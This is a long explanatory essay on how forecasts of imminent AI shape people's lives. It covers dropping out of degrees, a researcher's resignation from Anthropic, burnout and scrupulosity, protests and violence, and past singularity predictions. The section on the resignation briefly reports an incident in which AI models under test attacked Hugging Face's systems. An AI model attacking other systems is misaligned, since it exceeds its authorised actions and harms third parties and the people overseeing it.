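Taking the year off is the best plan if the student learns which future they are in during that year, and only slightly worse than finishing straight away if they learn nothing. A year may well be too short to find out how soon AI will arrive, but it is long enough for the student to find out whether they like the work and are good at it. That affects m and is probably easier to discover than T.

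Before taking leave, the student should get the terms of return in writing and check what happens to any scholarship, loan or visa. Leave makes little sense if the university won't promise to take them back.

Work done while enrolled also makes finishing more attractive. A student who works full time for three months each summer produces a quarter of a full-time worker's output. With four years left, this lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.75. Producing half of a full-time worker's output lowers it to 1.5, though a demanding course limits how much work a student can do alongside it. Students can also try out an employer over the summer before giving anything up.

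### Doctorates

A doctorate takes longer than finishing a bachelor's degree, so short timelines seem at first to count heavily against it. If work will matter for eight years and the doctorate takes five, a student who produces nothing useful during it has three years left. By the formula, the doctorate must then multiply the student's later output by 2.67 to break even.

Doctoral students do research, though, and if it is worth 80% as much as what they would do in a job, the threshold falls to 1.33. If AI makes their work useless after four years and they never graduate, they have lost only a fifth of what they could have done. It therefore makes sense to start a doctorate only if the research would be worth doing without the title. That depends largely on the supervisor. A supervisor who lets a student work on an urgent problem from the first year is a much safer choice than one who promises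 interesting work after three years on someone else's project.

The subject of the degree matters as well. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will exist in 2027, a doctorate in machine learning that begins that autumn could lose much of its value before the student has chosen a thesis topic. A doctorate that prepares someone to advise governments might stay useful for longer, because officials may still want human advisers after AI can write the papers.

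For someone halfway through a degree, the calculation should include only the remaining years. Many American programmes award a master's degree to students who leave partway, so they lose less by leaving. The machine-learning student in the London essay may have been right to leave his lab even if his forecast was wrong.

### Should a career follow the forecast?

In December 2024, eight months before the Forbes article, Jurković wrote a LessWrong post on how to act if AGI was three years away, which would be the end of 2027. His estimate of "maybe four years" in the article would be the second half of 2029. If both were his best guesses at the time, his expected date became more than a year and a half later in eight months, a shift almost as long as the two years of study in the examples above. A student who left because of the first estimate would have had less reason to leave by the time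 of the second.

A campaigner for an indefinite pause in AI development argued on the EA Forum in April 2025 that people in the field should spend much less time discussing AI timelines. The campaigner thought that good plans work under many timelines, and that anyone who has to change strategy with every new model has probably chosen a fragile strategy. The campaigner had seen people drop projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which was often worse. These people seemed to think that work left unfinished at their median predicted date would count for nothing.

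A simple example supports this complaint. Suppose a project produces one unit of good in 2027, two in 2028, three in 2029 and four in 2030. Someone leaves it at the start of 2027, spends six months searching, and finds another that produces 1.5 units a year. If AI makes both projects useless at the end of 2028, the old project will have produced 3 units and the new one 2.25. If that happens at the end of 2030, the totals are 10 and 5.25. Switching does more good only if the new project is much better at the start, or if the old one produces almost nothing until it is finished. A degree often produces little until it is finished, so the campaigner's argument applies better to half-built organisations than to half-finished courses.

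Another forum user agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought better forecasts would still improve important decisions. Forecasts had also persuaded people in government with many other problems to take AI seriously. The two disagreed mainly about whom the field needed to convince. The campaigner wanted to win over the public, and thought forecasts caused panic and invited quibbling. The other user thought a definite forecast could help people who had concluded nothing could be done.

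Neither position is enough for a 20-year-old to decide what to do. Todd asks whether to use the influence you have now or keep building it into the 2030s, and the answer to that does depend on the dates. If AI hasn't taken off by the early 2030s, he expects it to take much longer, which would give a student who graduates in 2028 time to become an experienced official or researcher. If it takes off sooner, the people with the most influence will mostly be those who already have jobs in the field, and a new dropout is unlikely to be among them. This is a good reason for most students to build skills, and for a few with an unusually good offer to take it.

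### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon's problem was the work itself. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic making models more capable. On September 8, 2026, he resigned in seven posts on X.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get to superintelligence first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack.

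*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher was leaving the industry altogether, though he didn't write as if the end were certain. He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and thought agreements to slow down had become more achievable because of a recent incident in which AI models under test attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought that preventing a global race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

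Coxon also gave up money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, though, and few people who quit a job over AI will have anything comparable to fall back on.

If he had waited two more months, he could have kept the Anthropic shares and given them to a cause he believed in. But he would have spent those months helping to build something he thought was dangerous, and critics could then have accused him of making money from the company before speaking out. Giving up the shares may be worth it for someone who mainly wants the public to believe them. A researcher who plans to leave quietly doesn't need that credibility and has more reason to wait.

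Several colleagues backed Coxon and kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

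Neither company had commented when the Associated Press wrote the story that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), Amodei later replied that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. So Coxon and his former colleagues mostly agreed about the danger, but disagreed about whether a worried person should help a company that might be more careful than its rivals.

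Coxon had also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what people inside the companies believe than of any particular wrongdoing.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI, argued in a hostile article, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he joined either company and had timed his exit for publicity. Much of Goertzel's evidence about Coxon's past is second-hand. If Goertzel is right, the resignation wasn't the sudden conversion of a neutral engineer, but Coxon never claimed in his posts that it was. Having held a belief for years doesn't make it foolish to act on it, and someone who resigns as a warning would want people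 to notice.

### Quitting or organising

Other researchers who quit can't count on an audience the size of Coxon's. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's posts with Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. All three gave similar warnings. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing helped, because the public had turned against data centres since the earlier two, and suggests that posts can also spread widely for fairly arbitrary reasons. Someone deciding whether to quit in protest should ask whether they would still do it if they reached only as many people as Sharma did, or nobody at all.

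Without publicity, one resignation may change little. If a company can soon replace a researcher with somebody 90% as productive, it loses only a tenth of the researcher's contribution, plus whatever it loses while the post is empty. The same is true of safety researchers, who may be easier to replace than they think. Someone who feels that the work is wrong in itself may still reasonably refuse to do it, even if somebody else will.

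Employees can also put pressure on a company while they work there. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Coxon asked researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", which they could do together without resigning, though Nolan presents Coxon's final post as a call for other employees to follow his lead.

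Joe Carlsmith, who also worries about AI, had moved in the opposite direction ten months earlier. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his move from a foundation where he had led research into the risks of powerful AI to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its model, Claude. He and Coxon could both have been right, because Carlsmith was going to work on how a model behaves, while Coxon was helping to make models more powerful.

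An employee who is unsure about resigning can usually try to organise colleagues first, which is much harder to do after leaving. But staying can limit what an employee says publicly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly without leaving, but they are senior safety researchers at a company whose chief executive largely agreed with them. A junior engineer elsewhere might be punished for doing the same, and should have some savings before trying.

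## Does the sense of urgency cause overwork, guilt and mental illness?

Some people say they have overworked or felt constant guilt because they expected an AI catastrophe. The evidence that this belief makes people mentally ill is much weaker. The best-known case also involved psychedelic drugs and earlier mental health problems, and anxious people may be more likely to take an interest in AI risk.

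### Why rest can look like negligence

A researcher who thinks AI leaves only ten years to work in could conclude that taking an evening off to watch a film lets somebody die. If a career cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average, or one for every ten of its 80,000 working hours. If the career does the same amount of good in only ten years, or about 20,000 hours, it saves one life for every two and a half hours of work.

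This guilt has no natural stopping point, because nobody can tell a researcher when they have done enough to prevent extinction, and each extra hour of work seems as valuable as the last. In an essay that drew on conversations with a few hundred people who were starting to take such scenarios seriously, Salamon described how the guilt extends to small pleasures. A person wonders whether they may ever buy hot cocoa again, or goes to the beach only because relaxing is on their to-do list.

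Exhausted people make more mistakes and notice less, which matters a great deal in a field where nobody is sure what to do. As they fall behind, they feel guiltier and rest even less.

The calculation goes wrong by treating every hour as equally productive. Suppose a researcher who works at a steady pace produces one unit of work a year. By overworking, they could produce 1.3 units in the first year, but they would burn out and produce only 0.5 in the second. If p is the chance that their work will still matter in the second year, overworking is better only when

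1.3 + 0.5p > 1 + p,

which means p must be below 60%. On Soares's forecast, p is about 93%. Even someone who saw a one in three chance that their work would stop mattering within a year should keep the steady pace. These outputs are invented, and a person who recovers from a hard month in a week can afford to work that way more often. But the size of the stakes makes no difference to the comparison. Whether the work could save a thousand lives or a billion, both sides grow by the same factor.

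### Scrupulosity and conscientiousness

People in the AI safety community often call this kind of guilt scrupulosity. Clinicians use the word for a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which a person has intrusive, distressing thoughts and repeats certain acts in response. *From Doubt to Direction* (2025), a paper on scrupulosity in young people, says OCD affects about 2% of adults and that its symptoms take up time, cause significant distress and interfere with daily life. In religious scrupulosity, a person may confess compulsively and never feel forgiven. The International OCD Foundation's page *Moral Scrupulosity* says the moral form involves a fear of acting against one's own moral values or society's idea of what is good.

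Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *Clean Hands?*, identify three typical features of scrupulosity: perfectionism, chronic doubt with an intolerance of uncertainty, and "moral thought-action fusion", in which a person treats having a bad thought as morally similar to doing something bad. They distinguish scrupulosity from virtue on the grounds that a scrupulous person acts mainly to soothe their anxiety, which distorts their judgement of what the situation requires.

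Two researchers who repeat a safety test might both seem conscientious, even if only one of them has found a problem with it. That researcher repeats the test because the first run had a bug, and stops once the bug is fixed. The other finds nothing wrong but still feels uneasy, repeats the test, feels better for an hour and then starts again.

AI risk gives a scrupulous person a lot to worry about, since the possible harm is enormous and nobody can prove that a particular conversation or blog post won't contribute to it. But many people who feel guilty about taking a holiday don't have OCD. According to Metapsychology's review of *Clean Hands*, each of the three features also occurs in the general population, and the book's cases come from people who sought or received help. Forum posts can't show how many people in AI safety have OCD.

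### Does the subject make people anxious, or attract anxious people?

Good figures on burnout in AI safety are hard to find, so most of the evidence is based on impressions. Salamon wrote in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* that she saw people sacrifice their long-term abilities for work more often than she thought useful. She described some effective altruists wearing themselves out on more or less random machine-learning internships because of AI risk. A number of people had also told her that effective altruism or AI safety had left them unable to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. Salamon knew many people in the field, but those with problems may have been more likely to confide in her. She noticed similar behaviour among people on Twitter and her Lyft drivers, who treated other things as emergencies, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

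Even a large survey that found more mental illness in AI safety than elsewhere would not establish the cause. If 2% of people have OCD, and they are three times as likely as everyone else to take up AI safety, nearly 6% of people entering the field would already have OCD. A survey of current staff could also underestimate the harm, because the people whom the work harmed most may have left.

Some LessWrong users think doomsday fears can come from other anxieties. One worried about doomsday as a teenager and in their twenties, when the expected disasters were nuclear war and environmental collapse, and eventually traced the anxiety to a fear of their own death. Another knew two people with similar fears about the environment and suspected an underlying anxiety disorder. This user thought that blaming the state of the planet kept the two from talking to a friend or seeing a doctor.

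Others became distressed after reading about AI. One commenter was burned out for nearly a year after reading *AGI Ruin*, and wept at night imagining superintelligence taking away everyone they loved. They also said they had always had a low threshold for fear, pain and existential dread. The essay and this existing vulnerability may both have contributed to the breakdown. If so, a frightening forecast can harm a minority of readers even if most are fine.

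Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time. When a well-known group of forecasters sharply shortens its timelines, some people presumably change their own forecasts and others don't. Researchers who had already asked both groups about their sleep, working hours and mood could ask again and see whose answers had changed. They would still have to consider that anxious people may be quicker to accept bad news.

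### Jessica Taylor's account

The most detailed personal account is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* by Jessica Taylor (2021), a former MIRI researcher. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit close to MIRI that teaches reasoning techniques. Salamon led it at the time. Taylor joined MIRI in 2015 after a master's degree at Stanford, turning down a better-paid job at Google. She enjoyed the research, at least for a time, and thinks some of it is among her best work.

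In early 2017, Taylor writes, many people around her came to believe that human-level AI was coming soon. One prominent researcher was apparently telling people that it was 5 to 15 years away. MIRI became secretive, and managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. When Taylor doubted that human-level AI would come so soon, people tried hard to change her mind. They also told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, and discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when human-level AI would arrive. Over time she came to feel that it was "uniquely my job to solve the problem".

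Taylor had a psychotic break that October. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for several days she hardly moved for fear of hurting the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house, and was then severely depressed for months. She asks whether it is surprising that somebody who had learned to think a blog post could destroy the world would come to fear that her own thoughts could too.

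Her explanation is plausible, and the fear closely resembles thought-action fusion. But her account doesn't describe overwork. It was prompted by the account of a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation. MIRI put less time pressure on its staff than Leverage did, and Taylor had no trouble with an overfull calendar. She had also taken psychedelics to try to fix several deep mental problems at once, and had lost days of sleep. People with psychosis often have delusions about whatever already preoccupies them, so AI may have shaped what she feared without causing the illness.

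Taylor knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had been in psychiatric institutions, including at least one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Whether four cases is a lot depends on how many people were in that circle. If one young adult in 200 entered a psychiatric hospital each year, we would expect about four admissions over three years in a circle of 270 people, but fewer than one in a circle of 50.

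She also connected two suicides in the wider rationalist community with scrupulosity and attempts to improve their own minds. Both had ties to a splinter group that had turned against CFAR and seemed to her to attract very scrupulous people without easing their guilt. The group's beliefs may have endangered them more than any AI forecast did.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed Taylor's explanation. He said she had belonged to a different circle, which regarded MIRI and CFAR as corrupt and encouraged people to break free of conventional thinking, partly through psychedelics. He believed that most, and perhaps all, of the people who became psychotic had been involved with this circle or the splinter group. He thought MIRI had been right to be concerned about Taylor, and inferred that people there had told her to seek ordinary medical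 treatment. Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of this.

Taylor replied that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Her first essay had more than 200 points before Alexander commented. By the time she replied, it had fallen to 61 and his comment had 382. Many readers evidently found him convincing, but most of them had no way to check what had happened.

Someone replying from MIRI's side accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but staff who were there at the time remember the period differently. When another commenter described CFAR's staff as cut off from the outside world, one person who had worked there said their friendships outside the community had grown stronger. Taylor doesn't regret choosing MIRI, and she objects to treating "cult" as the main problem because she thinks ordinary companies often harm their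 employees' mental health too.

In March 2023, Ellen Huet brought Taylor's story to a much larger audience in Bloomberg Businessweek, alongside allegations of sexual harassment and abuse in the rationalist community. The article is not independent evidence about Taylor's illness, since it relies largely on Taylor's own account. The abuse allegations are serious, but they concern influential people mistreating others, which also happens in many communities that have no beliefs about an imminent catastrophe.

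### The community's own advice

Soares wrote the series *Replacing Guilt* in the mid-2010s, long before he became known for his retirement account. It was aimed at people who use guilt to push themselves to do good. In one essay, he argues that there will always be more work, so people who wait until everything is done to rest will never rest. He advises them to find a pace they can keep up.

In another essay in the series, Soares tells readers to "detach the grim-o-meter", meaning that they shouldn't match their mood to the state of the world. Somebody who did would be miserable all the time, and the misery would carry no useful information. Soares thinks a person can take a terrible problem seriously and still enjoy a picnic. This is good advice for readers who feel obliged to suffer. One LessWrong user worried that they weren't upset enough about AI and might be deceiving themselves about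 believing in the risk. When they pictured the end of the world to see how they would react, they felt mostly a calm sadness.

In a July 2022 post, Salamon argues that whether it makes sense to overwork in an emergency depends on how well people know what to do about it, as well as on how long it will last. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. Nobody has such a reliable plan for AI, so she thinks many people who are burning themselves out might help at least as much, even within five years, by building up general abilities, friendships and knowledge. She also opposes setting aside romantic or family plans because of AI risk, but says this is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

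Salamon accepts that a sense of emergency can do people good by waking them from complacency. She judges whether it has by how they live afterwards. Someone who exercises, studies and finally deals with old conflicts has probably woken up, while someone who lives on stimulants and has no time to read a textbook is probably exhausting themselves. A reader later wrote that the post had made them notice that emergencies attracted them because, as in a fire, there is only one thing to do, so they didn't have to weigh options or take responsibility for the rest of their life.

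But people who rest only because it makes them more productive are still following the rule that made them feel guilty. At the beach, they may worry that they aren't relaxing efficiently. Mowshowitz's advice that normal life is worth living avoids this problem because it treats an afternoon at the beach as valuable even if no research comes of it.

*Here's the exit* (2022), a LessWrong post by a writer who goes by Valentine, suggests that fear about AI works like an addiction. In this account, people have some older emotional pain that they can't bear to feel, and they distract themselves from it by thinking intensely about the end of the world. Valentine argues that they should "get sober" by facing the pain. Valentine later explained that this did not mean returning to conventional opinions about AI, but still saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dealt with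 this problem.

Several readers recognised themselves in Valentine's description. One, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said the advice would have been tremendously good for their health and for whether their work helped or harmed the world. Others objected that Valentine was generalising from personal experience. Two said they also expected AI to wipe out humanity, but their inner lives were nothing like this. Another complained that someone could use the argument to dismiss anything a person cares about, even a baseball team, by attributing any disagreement to the addiction.

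Another objection was that people have always done important work while still sorting out their emotions, and that "heal first, then work" can become another trap, because a person can spend years processing trauma as compulsively as others think about AI. One reader who already limited their exposure to the subject felt awful and helpless after even skimming the post. They thought Valentine was trying to frighten people out of one rigid rule and into another. The post describes a real pattern in some people, but Valentine had no grounds for applying it to everyone who is afraid of AI.

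In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explains how he stays calm while expecting the world to end. First, as a fiction writer, he finds the character who goes mad before the apocalypse too clichéd to become. Second, he tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself. He recalls someone who believed they were about to build AGI, heard his arguments, and then agonised over having almost destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near success, but he was exasperated that their guilt had made them the centre of the story again. Third, he simply decides to stay sane, and does not rehearse the idea that he will break down.

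Yudkowsky doubts that many people can copy these methods. He writes, "Doing crazy things because the world is ending is a skill issue", but adds that he doesn't mean people should feel bad about lacking the skill. If the cause is a shortage of some brain chemical, he thinks medication may well be easier and more effective than clearer thinking. A scrupulous reader could easily miss these qualifications and start to feel guilty about being distressed. The person who asked him to write the essay found his general attitude helpful, having noticed a tendency to be melodramatic about the risk. Another reader thought the essay missed the harder problem, which is that someone whose life got its meaning from leaving a mark on the world may not know what a sane response would be once they expect the world to end.

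Some people expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe soon and still stay calm. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* describes Ozy Brennan's interviews with some of them for Asterisk magazine. Matthew Gray, a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has multiple sclerosis but doesn't worry much about getting worse, because "I'm pretty sure the robots will kill me first". When Brennan objected that losing most of an expected 47 years would be upsetting, the interviewees answered that they could always have died early from a car accident or cancer. One reader rejected this reasoning because they hoped people would remember their work, which couldn't happen if an AI destroyed everything. Brennan chose people who were coping well, so the interviews don't show how common this calm is.

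### Hunger strikes and violence

In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. One sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco for about a month. Two others sat outside Google DeepMind in London and stopped sooner, one after about a week. One of the London protesters wanted DeepMind to commit to halting development of more powerful models if other companies did too.

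A hunger strike is a drastic sacrifice, but it is also a long-established form of protest, used by suffragettes and prisoners who did not believe a global catastrophe was imminent. The AI protesters who went on hunger strike had a public demand and could stop at any time, as they all did. Their situation was quite different from that of someone who ruins their health through overwork because they feel they have no right to rest.

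Violence is much rarer. In the clearest recent case, which is still in court, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on April 10, 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder, among other crimes. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, had written about his opposition to AI companies, and was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

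*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police also investigated whether he had help, and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. His lawyer told reporters that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. If that is right, it is unclear, as in Taylor's case, whether fear of AI caused the illness or only shaped its content. Either way, people who publish frightening forecasts should expect a few of their readers to be seriously mentally ill.

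Prosecutors have also brought murder charges against people linked to the splinter group that turned against CFAR, over a shooting at a traffic stop in Vermont and a stabbing in California. The group had its own grievances and moral doctrines, so these cases are poor evidence of how AI forecasts affect people.

In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI, which campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence, announced that it had expelled a member who had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. It had also warned the police that he might be a danger to people who work at AI companies.

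## What became of people who planned their lives on earlier predictions?

Several well-known predicted dates for superhuman AI have passed. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought it would probably arrive in 2008 or 2010. Very few people have said publicly how they now judge the decisions they based on such dates. The regrets they mention are mostly about children, careers and years of fear. Anyone who stopped saving in 2016 also missed a decade of unusually high stock returns.

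### Yudkowsky's early dates

The 17-year-old Yudkowsky wrote in *Nanotechnology* (1996), an email to a stranger, that human history would end in less than thirty years. He assumed that computers could perform 10¹² operations a second and the human brain 10¹⁷. If computers doubled in power every 18 months, they would match the brain in about 25 years. Machines would then take over the research, and each doubling would take half as long as the one before. Starting at 18 months, these doublings would take three years in total, so he expected the singularity in about 2025. He admitted in the email that the argument was implausible.

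Over the next five years he moved the date closer. The table draws on two of his documents, *The next 100 months* (1999) and *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), and on passages that Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

| Written | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | Singularity in about 2025 |
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with extinction the likely result |
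| October 1999 | His institute announces a test of its AI in July 2007 (a hope) |
| 2000 | AI smarter than humans by 2010, preferably by 2005 (a target) |
| 2001 | AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably in 2008 or 2010 |

In January 2001 a reader who was nearly 50 remarked that Yudkowsky's predicted date had moved from 2035 to 2025 to 2008, and that by 2008 the reader would not yet have retired or paid off their mortgage. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001) that the date had changed mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he thought nanotechnology was advancing much faster than he had expected.

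He warned the reader not to count on escaping the mortgage, because his range ran to 2020. But he also wrote that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that the reader could "go ahead and rely on it". A 25-year-old who took that literally and never saved would have turned 50 in 2026. Saving $10,000 a year for those 25 years at a 7% return would have produced about $632,000. There is no sign that the reader or anyone else followed the advice that far.

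Some of these dates were targets rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting his 2005 target if somebody gave him $100 million a year. His forecast was roughly 2008 to 2015, which he had widened to 2005–2020 until a date outside the range seemed unlikely, but both ranges turned out to be wrong.

In 1996 he predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2025, and that date has held up better than the others. Superintelligence did not arrive that year, but if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, his forecast will probably be off by less than a decade. He abandoned it for an earlier date when he became confident that he knew how to build superintelligence himself. Coming close wouldn't prove that his teenage reasoning was good, but his change of mind is a warning about people who shorten their timelines because of a private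 insight.

### The institute and the disavowal

The nanotechnology forecast shaped some people's careers. According to Garfinkel, it was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. Yudkowsky thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology, so the institute planned to build a superintelligence before that happened. It also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, whose documentation promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically handle.

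Neither the nanotechnology nor the superintelligence arrived when predicted, and little came of Flare. But the people at the institute had spent those years thinking about advanced AI, and they went on to study how to make it safe long before most researchers were interested. Anyone who now thinks that question is important would say the mistaken forecast led to useful careers.

Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel found this inadequate. In his reading, when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to see that a superintelligence might be dangerous, and doesn't discuss his habit of making dramatic, overconfident predictions.

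Garfinkel's later examples include Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing a program that could improve itself using little computing power. He suggested that economic output might then plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and the amount of knowledge a system had absorbed, which is closer to how AI has developed.

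Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, and later wrote that he had simply chosen the ones that came to mind. One critic replied that Yudkowsky was among the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, that people who break new ground make big claims, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still give unreliable probabilities. Originality is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but Garfinkel's point matters more to someone deciding whether to pay into a pension, because that decision depends on whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

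### Other people's dates

Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of the singularity, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by this range, which has four years left, in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). Goertzel, who later wrote the hostile article about Coxon, gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that three years later he told another audience that seven years were left. He had said it would take ten years only if people really tried, so he could attribute the missed date to a lack of effort.

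A less famous forecaster posted a personal timeline online in December 2010 and argued for sticking to it, saying computers were already powerful enough. Ten years later, the forecaster added a note to *Futurist Thought and Singularity* (2010), accepting that the singularity had obviously not happened but pointing out that the deep learning revolution had.

Timelines shortened again around 2016 and 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Around then, Taylor heard that a prominent researcher expected human-level AI in 5 to 15 years. That range ends in 2032, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Timelines shortened further after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Kokotajlo has said that his kept getting shorter from 2020 to 2024.

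### Forecasts that were too slow

A list of failed singularity dates leaves out people who underestimated AI. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the essay *The Singularity Is Far* in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. Aaronson thought superintelligent AI was possible within a century but less likely than people supposed. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he was radically uncertain about the timing. People worried about AI mocked him for his earlier views, and he later wrote *On being wrong about AI*.

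*Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, compares experts' predictions from a 2016 survey with what happened. AI reached some milestones earlier than the experts expected and others later. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected it to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert by 2026, which Asterisk counts as achieved in 2022. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and no robot had done so when the article appeared.

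In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI. Forum users disagree in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* about whether this forecast has aged worse than Yudkowsky's views. An arrival in 2030 wouldn't refute the forecast, because a median of 2050 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. But anyone who planned on 2050 as the date would have been badly unprepared for the past few years. Matthew Barnett had built a forecasting model that pointed to human-level language models by 2030, but didn't trust it. After using ChatGPT, Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that it might have been wiser to trust the model.

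A bad forecast can hurt people who plan their lives around slow AI progress, as well as students who drop out because they expect to die. One person left a doctorate in AI in 2016 because they thought deep learning was a fad. They were later amazed by how hard it had been to see something that was obviously working.

### People who can look back

It is hard to find even ten people who have publicly described a choice they made because of an earlier AI forecast and how they feel about it now. None of them describes reaching old age without savings because they had expected the singularity to come first. Most still take part in the community's forums, so people who left in embarrassment or lost interest are probably missing from this group.

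Valentine's account is the most regretful. Valentine had been trying to save the world for about a decade before co-founding CFAR in 2012, left in 2018, and concluded two years later that fear of the end had worked "like an addictive drug". Valentine remembers the early 2010s as hopeful and exciting, when people came to CFAR's first workshops because they thought they could make the world saner. The workshops were good, in Valentine's view, but never produced the extraordinary people they were supposed to. Valentine also suspects that CFAR's main effect on AI was to help inspire Musk to create OpenAI, in which case years of trying to prevent the danger may have brought it closer.

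Another veteran seems to feel vindicated. In the discussion of *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, a commenter in their forties recalled campaigning about the singularity in their twenties. Some of their relatives still think it is far away because they haven't revised their opinion since arguing about it ten years ago. The commenter finds it disorienting to see the world so differently from their family, but expresses no regret about how they spent their twenties.

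Cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, was an earlier way to act on a forecast of miraculous technology. A commenter on *Requiem for a transhuman timeline* recalls asking, at age five, whether they would die. Their mother promised that people would cure ageing before the child grew old, and that if they didn't, the family would bring the child back. The parents were arranging cryonics for the whole family at the time. The commenter remembers this vision of the future fondly, as the nearest thing the family had to a religion.

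By 2022, people with short timelines disagreed about whether cryonics was still worthwhile. One respondent to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* saw no point in it, another worried less about signing up their parents, and a third thought there was a decent argument that it mattered more than before. The same forecast can support either conclusion, because a frozen person may have to wait only a couple of decades for revival if AI goes well, but nobody will be left to revive them if it goes badly.

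The people who changed their lives after GPT-3 have had less time to judge the results. One person started seeing a counsellor when their timelines shortened by about twenty years within a few months. They wrote in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* that the change was like receiving a terminal diagnosis that few other people shared. Antidepressants helped. The person moved their career towards AI, held more parties for the people they loved and spent more freely, but continued to save for retirement. This is one of the happier accounts, and these choices would have been reasonable with much longer timelines.

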